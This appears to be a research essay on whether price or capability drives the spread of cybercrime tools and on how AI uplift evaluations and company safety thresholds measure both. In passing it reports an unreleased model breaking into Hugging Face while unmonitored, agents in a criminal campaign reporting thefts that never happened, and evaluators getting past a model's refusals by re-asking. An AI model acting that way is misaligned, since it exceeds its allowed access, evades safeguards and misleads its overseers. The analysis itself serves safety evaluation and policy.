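Effectiveness and cost may matter at different stages. A tool would first have to work well enough to be worth using, and its cost would then determine how far it spreads.

Such a threshold explains why forum members in 2025 used chatbots for phishing emails and filler articles but rarely for hacking. The models already wrote well enough for the emails and articles, and a lower price would not have made them good enough at hacking. The threshold also explains the decline of exploit kits, which fell below it when too few computers were left to infect. Undressing apps were good enough for harassers early on, but fraudsters needed better fakes.

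For anyone seeking a profit, however, "well enough" depends on cost, because the average attempt has to bring in more than it costs. A spammer who earns $39 per sale would need more than six sales per thousand letters to cover the cheapest postal mailing, but only about 0.09 sales per million emails to cover a fully used rented botnet. The move from post to botnets therefore lowered the threshold about 75,000-fold. Spam became good enough because it was cheap, and a success rate that would have been hopeless by post came close to breaking even.

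The minimum effectiveness a tool needs is closer to fixed for people whose goal isn't money. For example, a booter that can't disconnect an opponent is useless to a gamer, even if it is free.

Ransomware fits this reading worst. It worked in 2013 and was free to use by 2015, so its main growth should have come soon afterwards. It may have, since researchers had counted 505 ransomware families by 2018. But ransom payments quadrupled in 2020, long after ransomware had passed any reasonable threshold. Further improvements clearly affected how much money ransomware made, whether or not they attracted more attackers. Some criminals also paid for the Office exploit builder ThreadKit despite free alternatives, so quality can still influence buyers after a tool is good enough.

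A more general problem is that the threshold is easy to set after the fact, by judging whether a cheap tool was good enough by whether it spread. A fair test would set the threshold before anyone knew the outcome. The chatbots come closest, because forum members were already complaining in 2025 that the models were too weak for serious hacking, a year before agents became common in attacks. But this is one case, and nobody wrote down in advance how good a model would have to be.

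### Business models and bottlenecks

Some researchers look for the explanation in how criminals organise their work. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, compare cybercriminals with the founders of technology start-ups and propose a model with six stages, which can be applied to ransomware:

| Stage | Example from ransomware |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Strong encryption and Bitcoin |
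| Barriers to entry | Writing the software, until affiliate programmes supplied it |
| Pathways to scale | Recruiting affiliates and buying access from brokers |
| Bottlenecks | Breaking in, negotiating and getting victims to pay |
| Weak defence | Victims without backups, and gangs that return after police raids |
| Saturation | Competition for victims who are still willing to pay |

Unlike other start-ups, a malware gang can't raise venture capital and must pay for new products out of its profits, according to a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog where the researchers summarised the model. The post describes the gang as running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This lack of funding helps explain why upfront cost matters so much. Customers who rented Blackhole by the month, and affiliates who gave up a fifth of each ransom, in effect paid extra because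 they had little money to start with.

The strongest form of the argument is that a cheaper or better tool makes little difference unless it eases whatever most limits criminals. The trade in counterfeit software collapsed because sellers could no longer find banks to take their customers' money, even though spam was as cheap to send as ever. LockBit gave all its affiliates the same software, yet many apparently never received a ransom. The growth in ransomware payments around 2020 came largely from attackers choosing richer victims and threatening to publish their files, neither of which required better encryption.

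Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, argue that cybercrime needs very little technical novelty. One of their examples is a 17-year-old who impersonated a gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts for the fake site. They consider the fraud run-of-the-mill, although the judge called it sophisticated. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method older than they were. Collier and Clayton also say that phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years.

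They attribute most of the direct, serious harm to people they call entrepreneurs, who combine other people's tools into a working business and rarely understand the technology. These entrepreneurs tend to enter a type of crime after better tools and services have reduced the skill it requires. That suggests cost matters, but they also find ways to make attacks more profitable without improving the code. For example, many ransomware victims struggled to buy and send Bitcoin, so gangs set up customer service to help them pay.

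Organisation also depends on trust. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, asks how criminals who distrust one another so intensely built such a large industry. On the Russian market that Allodi studied, adverts for exploit kits drew about ten times as many replies as adverts for other exploit packages. Yet few people sold kits, because customers would rent only from well-established sellers. Buyers also distrusted criminal chatbots, with good reason.

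But the business explanation partly overlaps with cost and effectiveness, because relieving any bottleneck changes the attacker's costs or expected income. A new bank raises the chance that a sale goes through, and a good negotiator raises the average ransom. The six stages are more useful for identifying which cost or step to watch than for settling whether cost or effectiveness matters more. With six to choose from, it is also easy to find one that explains any result afterwards.

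The business explanation is also weaker for people who aren't running a business. Users of the Telegram bot didn't have to negotiate a ransom or find a bank, so ease of use could affect them much more directly. People also have motives that a calculation of costs and returns leaves out. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers to hacking forums value companionship and a sense of identity as much as the knowledge, which may be one reason AI tutors have not replaced the forums.

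### Tools that worked but did not spread

So far the comparison has relied mostly on tools that became popular. Many powerful tools stay obscure, which suggests that effectiveness alone isn't enough to make a tool spread. Allodi cites research suggesting that attackers only ever use about 15 percent of publicly known software flaws.

Zero-day exploits are among the most effective tools an attacker can have. They use flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed, so software makers have usually not fixed them and antivirus programs don't recognise the attack. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched for such attacks in data from 11 million computers running software from the security company Symantec. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since been disclosed, then checked whether anyone had downloaded those files before the disclosure.

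*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

Disclosure made the exploits less effective, because software makers could fix the flaws and antivirus companies could detect the attacks. It also made them far cheaper. A secret exploit could sell for $5,000 to $250,000, but once a flaw was public, other criminals could copy an existing exploit or work out their own. Attacks increased as the exploits became cheaper and less effective, which is hard to explain if effectiveness mainly drives spread.

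Zero-days stay rare partly because of their price, but also because heavy use would expose the flaw, so anyone who has such an exploit may save it for valuable targets. The researchers' method missed some types of attack, including many carried out through websites, and an average of eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts already knew about. The data therefore undercount the early attacks, but probably not by enough to cancel out the largest increases.

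The Conficker worm was an exception. It infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. A worm copies itself from one machine to the next, so a single group can cause an enormous number of infections. Conficker is therefore an example of mass infection rather than adoption by many separate attackers.

Specialists are still the main users of zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers used in 2025 and linked nine to groups seeking money. In one campaign, extortionists using the name CL0P exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a fix was available, then emailed executives at many organisations to demand payment. For the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies give more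 customers access to zero-days, but at least one of the best known charges high prices.

AI may weaken both reasons zero-days are rare. The whole AI search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than some individual zero-days sell for. An attacker who can find another flaw cheaply has less reason to save the first one. However, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

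Apparently no one has used Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, outside research. A program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows, which can let an attacker take over the machine. The first study, in 2014, found 110 of 129 memory modules vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that a newer version, Phoenix, took full control of computers with modern memory in less than two minutes. Yet Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone outside academia had used Rowhammer for an attack when they wrote *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025).

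A large field test suggests why. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, built a fully automated version and distributed it online and on thousands of USB sticks. Volunteers sent back 1,006 results from 822 computers. The software first had to work out how each computer arranged its memory, which it did in 453 tests. It changed bits in only 126 tests, or 12.5 percent of the total.

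That rate is close to Blackhole's infection rate of 9 to 14 percent, and the researchers consider it high enough to interest criminals. But Blackhole's rate counts infected computers, while the Rowhammer rate measures success at changing a bit, which is only an early step in an attack. Many of the tools also relied on a memory setting not normally available on a victim's computer.

It is hard to say whether high cost or low effectiveness limits Rowhammer's spread. An expert can spend time adapting the attack to one machine, which is expensive, or run the automated version, which usually fails. Phishing and exploiting weak passwords are easier, and because criminals choose between tools, an attack that works can still be a poor choice.

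Collier and Clayton observe that most truly novel attacks are never used on a large scale. The exceptions they give are Heartbleed in 2014 and a flaw in the Java component Log4j in 2021. Both flaws were in widely used software and very easy to exploit, and attackers could hit very large numbers of systems within hours.

Cheap darknet ransomware and criminal chatbots failed for the opposite reason. Almost anyone could get them, but few buyers seem to have achieved much with them. Together, the failed tools support the threshold reading better than the six main cases do, although they too are hand-picked, because some were effective but too costly or difficult, and others were cheap but worked too poorly.

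### Why the scores are uncertain

Six cases are very few. If the cases were independent and cost and effectiveness were equally likely to come first in each, cost would still come first in at least five of the six about 11 percent of the time.

The cases are not independent. Exploit kits infected the computers that botnets used to send spam, and one kit, Blackhole, also delivered CryptoLocker. Ransomware affiliates now buy access from brokers, who obtain it partly with stolen passwords. A change in one market could therefore help several tools spread, so counting each tool separately overstates the amount of evidence. Undressing apps are the least connected to the other cases, but much of their improvement came from the same advances in AI that produced the chatbots.

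Price records usually begin after a trade is under way. There are few reliable prices for the spam software of the 1990s, and the booter data start when the services already had thousands of customers, so an earlier change in price could be missing from both records. Accounts of effectiveness have a different bias. Collier and Clayton point out that hacked companies, police and security firms all benefit from describing an attack as sophisticated, so news and industry reports probably exaggerate how advanced the tools were.

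Defenders create another bias by reacting to whatever becomes common. Mail providers improved their filters because there was so much spam, and browser makers had good reason to fix the flaws that exploit kits used most. Tools therefore tend to become less effective after they spread, while competition between sellers may make them cheaper. Anyone who compares tools only after they become popular will tend to find low prices and poor success rates, even if the tools first spread because they worked well.

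## How uplift evaluations measure cost and capability

AI companies can test a model before criminals adopt it. These tests estimate uplift, which is how much the model adds to what someone could do with existing tools. In some tests, evaluators compare people who can use the model with people who can't. In others, they give the model a task and see whether it can finish alone. Evaluators often report only a success rate, which reveals little about cost without a record of the time and money spent.

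### Trials with people

In a controlled trial, the organisers recruit people of a chosen skill level, such as beginners, and give a random half of them the model. The others can use only the internet and other ordinary tools. Everyone attempts the same task by the same deadline, and the organisers compare the share of each group that succeeds. Random assignment matters because more capable people may be quicker to take up AI, which may be one reason scammers who use it seem to earn more.

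Small trials can miss a large effect if the task is hard. Suppose 50 people work with the model and 50 without it, and 10 succeed with it and 5 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, at 20 percent compared with 10 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points.

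Measuring only success rates can also miss savings in time. Counting only clicks would have shown no uplift in the spear-phishing experiment described earlier, where the AI system's advantage was writing each email much faster. Organisers can detect these savings by recording how long each participant works.

Price is harder to study this way. If the organisers supply the model for free, they cannot learn how many people would have paid for it. The participants also face no risk of arrest and have already agreed to attempt the task. Booters and undressing apps spread by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried. A trial can estimate *p*, the chance of success, but not how many more people would make an attempt.

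### Tests of a model working alone

Most automated hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Evaluators can score thousands of attempts without recruiting anyone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between uplift, where AI helps a person attack, and autonomy, where it carries out the whole attack. The researchers use capture-the-flag challenges to measure uplift and 32 more realistic environments to measure autonomy. An AI agent works alone in both tests, and the researchers treat its success in the capture-the-flag challenges as a sign of how much it would help a human attacker.

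The agents' scores could understate or overstate what people would achieve with AI help. The agents often solved a challenge on the first try but rarely recovered from a mistake, so a skilled person who corrected them might get much better results. A beginner might do worse than the scores suggest, like the forum members who could not turn a chatbot's code into a working program.

Automated biology tests have a similar gap. The same research group, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests whether models know hazardous facts and can find errors in laboratory instructions. A model that does well could give good advice, but the score doesn't measure whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory or what the equipment would cost.

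Results also depend on how much effort evaluators allow the model. In one set of tests at Google DeepMind, the model could enter only 30 commands per challenge, whereas a real attacker can let an agent run for two weeks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the policies of twelve AI companies and found no sign in five of them that the company matched its test methods to what real attackers could do.

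Underestimating a model can have serious consequences. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### From success rates to dollars

A low success rate is reassuring only if attempts are expensive. In Anthropic's simulated attacks on smart contracts, the agent succeeded in only 0.07 percent of runs, but each run cost so little that the attacks made a small profit. If each run had cost ten times as much, the attacker would have lost more than $15,000 per success.

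The search that found the OpenBSD flaw was also cheap, although only one of its many runs found that flaw. In both cases the evaluators published the cost of both failed and successful runs, so readers can work out what an attacker would have to spend.

These figures may still leave out the cost of checking the results. A capture-the-flag challenge confirms success automatically, but the agents in one ARTEX campaign reported thefts that had never happened. If someone earning $30 an hour had to spend ten minutes checking each smart-contract run, the cost per success would rise from $1,738 to about $8,900, with wages making up about 80 percent. A program can check whether money has left a smart contract, but many other attacks are harder to verify.

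Evaluators can also convert success rates into savings on human labour. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 for a task, and an attacker first tries a model that costs $5 per attempt. If the model succeeds 40 percent of the time and its failures are obvious, the average cost falls to $1,205, because the attacker pays the expert only when the model fails. At a 6 percent success rate, the average cost is $1,885. The attacker could save more by letting the model try again, unless it keeps failing for the same reason.

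### Which parts of an attack become cheaper

A test can show that a model does one task cheaply without showing how much cheaper the whole attack becomes. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a four-stage method to estimate the change in the cost of the whole attack. They propose tracking the cost of a typical basket of cyberattacks, which they compare to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods.

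The researchers first selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks, from records that included more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose types that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. Choosing attacks likely to benefit from AI helps direct attention to where it is needed, but it could also make AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole look larger than it is.

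The second stage is to find the bottlenecks. Ten security experts at Google estimated how long an average Google security expert would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, without AI. The researchers then converted that time into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
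|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | Communicates with the hijacked machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
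| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

The $206,700 for weaponization is about five months of one expert's work. The figure for actions on objectives comes mostly from one espionage campaign, SolarWinds. Without SolarWinds, the average falls to $16,500.

Each phase's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save by helping with that phase alone. If a phase makes up a share *s* of the total and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the cost of the whole attack falls to 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* times the original. Making weaponization ten times cheaper would cut the total by about 32 percent, and making it free would cut it by 36 percent. If weaponization and reconnaissance were both free, the attacker would still pay about 45 percent of the original cost.

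A fall in cost as large as the one that created spam would therefore require AI to take over nearly every phase of an attack. An agent that can do six phases but needs an expert for the seventh may save far less than one that can do all seven, which is one reason to test complete attacks even if cost is the only concern.

The survey is a better guide to sophisticated attacks than to ordinary crime. The researchers chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and few criminals earn $500,000 a year. A booter customer pays about $20 for a service that covers every phase. The seven phases also leave out getting paid, a step that limited many of the criminals described earlier.

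For the third stage, the researchers matched 50 capture-the-flag challenges to the bottlenecks. The challenges had never been public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands, or kept trying slight variations of a plan that had already failed.

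The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40 percent. Its success rate was 30 percent in malware development, 11 percent in reconnaissance and 6 percent in exploiting flaws. The researchers consider evasion most relevant to installation and to command and control. The experts attributed less than 10 percent of an attack's cost to these two phases, so the model was strongest where it could save attackers the least labour. But avoiding detection can also raise the chance of success and lower the risk of arrest, and estimates based on working days don't include these benefits.

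The fourth stage combines the results into a score for how much a model lowers the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues say this score could include the time a task takes and the expertise a user needs. However, their published results are mainly success rates and a chart of possible savings by phase. The results include neither a dollar cost per solved challenge nor a comparison of working time with and without the model.

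They concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That was a reasonable reading of these results, but the model tested is now far behind the most capable models, so the method is likely to remain useful for longer than the scores.

### What the companies' thresholds count

AI companies use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level in a risk area must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links several capability thresholds to safeguards. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

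The table compares thresholds from Anthropic and OpenAI with a scenario that Stelling and colleagues quote from Meta's policy.

| Company and risk | What the model would have to do | Attacker's cost that would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them | Skill |
| Anthropic, new types of chemical and biological weapons | Replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Skill |
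| OpenAI, cyberattacks (Critical level) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Skill and time |
| Meta, cyberattacks | Automate a complete break-in at a well-protected company, cheaply or quickly | Money or time |

Most of these companies' capability thresholds describe a reduction in cost, in the broad sense used here. A beginner who makes a weapon with a model's help needs far less training than an expert, though the weapon may be no deadlier. Of the four companies, only Meta mentions price, describing an attack that costs "significantly less than cost of services on black market".

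OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached Critical, and released it as GPT-6 Astra by the end of the month. The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do with the right tools and access, so a model that finds an exploit for $100 and one that needs $100,000 could both qualify, although far more people could afford the first.

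The thresholds may soon change. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

Companies can set numerical limits on cost when they define capability thresholds. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research by replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at "competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Anthropic sets no such cost limit for chemical and biological weapons.

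There is a good argument for leaving price out of the weapons thresholds, because Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe harms, where one success could be a catastrophe. The well-funded team it describes has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model's fees would hardly deter such a team if the model could replace a specialist it could not recruit. The argument is much weaker for crimes that become serious through their volume, where an attacker may need hundreds of cheap attempts to get one success.

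### What counts as meaningful uplift

Companies often set thresholds that depend on uplift without defining how much uplift would cross them. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, and eight of the companies scored 10 percent or less on setting numerical risk thresholds. Many policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define the phrase.

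Where the policies give figures, they tend to measure harm to victims. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such figures help identify the worst outcomes, but evaluators can't estimate deaths or damage from a test in which a model solves 11 of 50 challenges.

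Most companies also did not track how risk changes after a test. Ten of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for monitoring outside factors, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of getting dangerous results from a model. Meta received 25 percent for acknowledging that money might become less of a barrier to misuse. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent, for considering evidence beyond its model tests.

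The review's scores are based on written commitments, so a company with good private tests and a vague policy would score badly. The scores also involve judgment, and the reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped one of the twelve companies write its policy. The reviewers assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy, but the newer one is no more precise about testing, since Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific details of which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

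The size of an uplift also depends on what evaluators compare the model with. Suppose 5 percent of beginners can complete a task using only the internet, and 20 percent can with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If a rival then releases an equally good model, evaluators who count the first model as an existing tool will find zero uplift from the second, even though beginners are still four times as likely to succeed as they were before either model existed.

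The same problem can hide a fall in price. If each new model costs 20 percent less to use than the last, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the price has fallen by almost 90 percent. Meta's policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, commits the company to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, which could exclude each of these small steps. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline, which is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

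## How to weight price against capability

Suppose evaluators test two models on the same kind of attack. Model A succeeds in 40 percent of attempts and costs $2,000 per attempt, while Model B succeeds in 10 percent and costs $50 per attempt. Each success costs an average of $5,000 with A and $500 with B, so an attacker whose only expense is the model's fees would choose B, even though A looks four times as dangerous on success rates alone.

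The ranking of the two tools can reverse when attempts carry other costs. If each attempt brings a 1 percent chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, this risk adds $1,000 to the cost of every attempt. An attacker needs an average of ten attempts per success with B and two and a half with A, so the risk adds $10,000 to the cost of each success with B and $2,500 with A.

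| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 10% |
| Fee per attempt | $2,000 | $50 |
| Cost per success, fees only | $5,000 | $500 |
| Cost per success with $1,000 of exposure per attempt | $7,500 | $10,500 |
| The same after fees fall 13-fold | about $2,900 | about $10,000 |

The cost per success is (*m* + *e*)/*p*, where *m* is the model's fee, *e* is everything else an attempt costs and *p* is the chance of success. The two models cost the same per success when *e* is $600. B is cheaper per success when *e* is lower than that, and A is cheaper when it is higher.

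Doubling *p* always halves the cost per success, but halving the fee reduces it only by half of the fee's share of the cost of an attempt. With $1,000 of exposure, the fee makes up two thirds of the cost of an attempt with A, so halving it saves a third. With B, the fee makes up about 5 percent, so halving it saves just over 2 percent. Price should therefore be weighted in proportion to its share of the cost of an attempt.

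An average cost also may not account for whether the attacker needs one particular victim. If failures are independent and go unnoticed, 22 attempts with B give a 90 percent chance of at least one success for $1,100, while A needs five attempts and $10,000. But in the laboratory tests of exploit kits, each exploit worked every time or never. If B works the same way, it can break into one target in ten, and repeated attempts on the other nine will fail. That is a problem for a spy who needs a particular target, but not for a spammer who can use any target.

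Price matters most when an attacker loses little from a failed attempt and profits from volume. Capability matters more when the attacker would lose a lot by failing, or when one success would be worth so much that the attacker would pay for even the more expensive model. Both rules assume the model is minimally competent, since one that never succeeds isn't worth buying at any price.

### Why a price at release soon goes out of date

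For evaluators, a new model's price is a poor guide to what the same capability will cost later. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year on average. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The early fall may be faster because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it.

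At the initial rate, model A's fee would drop from $2,000 to $680 in three months. If the attacker had no other costs, a fraud that brings in $3,000 per success would lose $2,000 per success at the release price but make $1,300 at the new one. With $1,000 of exposure per attempt, the fee would have to fall to $200 for the fraud to break even, which would take about 11 months at the average rate.

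Exposure also sets a minimum cost per success. Even if both models were free, a success would cost $2,500 with A and $10,000 with B, and only a safer attack or a higher success rate could reduce those amounts. As fees approach zero, capability therefore matters more relative to further fee cuts. After a 13-fold fall in both fees, the exposure above which A is the better choice drops from $600 to $46 per attempt.

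The 13-fold figure is uncertain for criminal uses because none of the five tests measures fraud or hacking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the fraud would take 12 to 17 months to break even. In the comments on Roodman and Bye's article, one reader suggests that investors may be subsidising current prices, which could make the trend harder to sustain. Another says that finished work also requires retries and checking, whose cost probably falls more slowly.

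Open-weight models are another reason to distrust a release price. A company can charge a high fee for a closed model, monitor its users and ban some of them, but it loses that control when a downloadable model becomes equally good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has stayed about the same.

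Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on what the tests measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability, on which some open-weight models are much closer to the frontier.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
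|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on better-protected networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
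| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

An attacker who waits a few months may also pay much less. Among tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

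A model that is good value for short tasks may not be good value for complete attacks. V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on a simulated company network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months earlier. Price per short task can therefore overstate how useful a cheap model is to criminals.

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model of training to show that cheaper computing doesn't let everyone catch up with the leaders. Performance is *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement widens access and raises the performance that a given budget buys. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they usually reach a dangerous ability first, and others reach it later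 as the cost falls. Developers who publish a model's weights speed up this spread by letting everyone else skip the cost of training.

A leading model's release is thus a good time to test its abilities, but too early to settle what they will cost. If a model passes a test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators could check every three months for the cheapest model that passes equally often. Tracking only the original model's price would miss attackers who switch models, as the ARTEX operator did when Opus 5.5 refused to help.

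### Price and capability in a risk model

Risk models can keep price and capability separate. Murray and colleagues built models for SaferAI using Bayesian networks, which link probabilities so that a change in one estimate updates the others that depend on it. Each step of an attack has its own chance of success, given that the previous step worked. The models estimate the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack separately. The researchers use scores on hacking tests to inform these estimates, and compare expected losses with today's best AI to losses with an AI that gets top marks on the tests.

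Better performance at one step may add little to the chance that a whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works 33 percent of the time. Making one step certain to work raises that to only 41 percent.

In a model of this kind, a lower price raises the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, while greater capability mainly raises the chance of success. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that AI could make existing attackers more efficient and also widen the pool of people able to attack. The table uses invented figures to show why both effects matter.

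| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 10% | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Lower price | 300 | 20 | 10% | $20,000 | $12 million |
| Greater capability | 100 | 10 | 40% | $20,000 | $8 million |
| Both | 300 | 20 | 40% | $20,000 | $48 million |

An evaluation that reported only success rates would show no change after the price cut, even though losses had risen sixfold. When a tool becomes both cheaper and more effective, the two effects multiply, so assessing each one alone would badly underestimate the total.

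The assumption that a lower price triples the number of attackers is the weak point, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how that number responds to price. Allodi's Russian market data come closest, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of price's effect. Capability also affects the number of attackers, because people are more likely to try something that works. Evaluators would do better to publish results for several assumptions than to settle on one.

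### Fraud, fake images, break-ins and weapons

Bulk fraud is the clearest case for giving weight to price. A failed phishing email costs the sender almost nothing, and the sender doesn't need any particular recipient to fall for it. In the spear-phishing experiment, AI-written emails already drew about as many clicks as an expert's, so evaluators would learn less from another small rise in the click rate than from the cost of running a campaign. For scams that involve long conversations, evaluators could measure the cost of each completed conversation, including any human help. Capability matters more when a scammer has spent weeks on one victim and a bad video call would waste all that work.

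Neither price nor realism is likely to help much in predicting the spread of tools that make fake sexual images. Many undressing sites offer free images, and AI-generated images in general are already close to as realistic as they can get. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early Midjourney models about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025, when guessing would get 50 percent right. People may be better at spotting a fake of someone they know, but a harasser often doesn't need to fool anyone.

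The more useful test is how much effort an ordinary user needs to get a recognisable image from one photograph, including how many refusals they meet. Safeguards on the newest models will not be enough if older ones produce equally usable pictures. Price may still matter for video, which costs much more to generate.

Evaluators need to consider both price and capability for break-ins. An attacker trying weak passwords on thousands of websites can tolerate a very low success rate, so the price of running agents matters a lot. Against a company with a good security team, one failed attempt may set off an alarm and ruin the operation. For such targets, evaluators should give more weight to whether a model can complete the whole attack undetected.

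Evidence from 2026 gives some reason not to assume that a new capability will be widely adopted at once. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. But the polls came before the October surge, and surveys of individuals can miss attacks on companies.

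Published reports of attacks involving AI increased. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. More attention from journalists and security companies may explain part of the increase, since the tracker counts only reported attacks.

Capability deserves the most weight for biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. The main question is whether the model helps people complete a step they otherwise could not. Their skill also matters, because a model that helps beginners widens the pool of possible attackers far more than one that helps only experts. Trials with beginners can measure that help even if they ignore price.

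Criminal markets are a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons. Spam and ransomware spread because sellers had repeat customers and attackers could fail many times and try again. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and a failed attempt could injure them or lead the police to them. A tool could be extremely dangerous with fewer than a thousand users, so a lack of mass adoption wouldn't show that the risk is low. Criminal markets are also a poor guide to government spying, which doesn't depend on volume.

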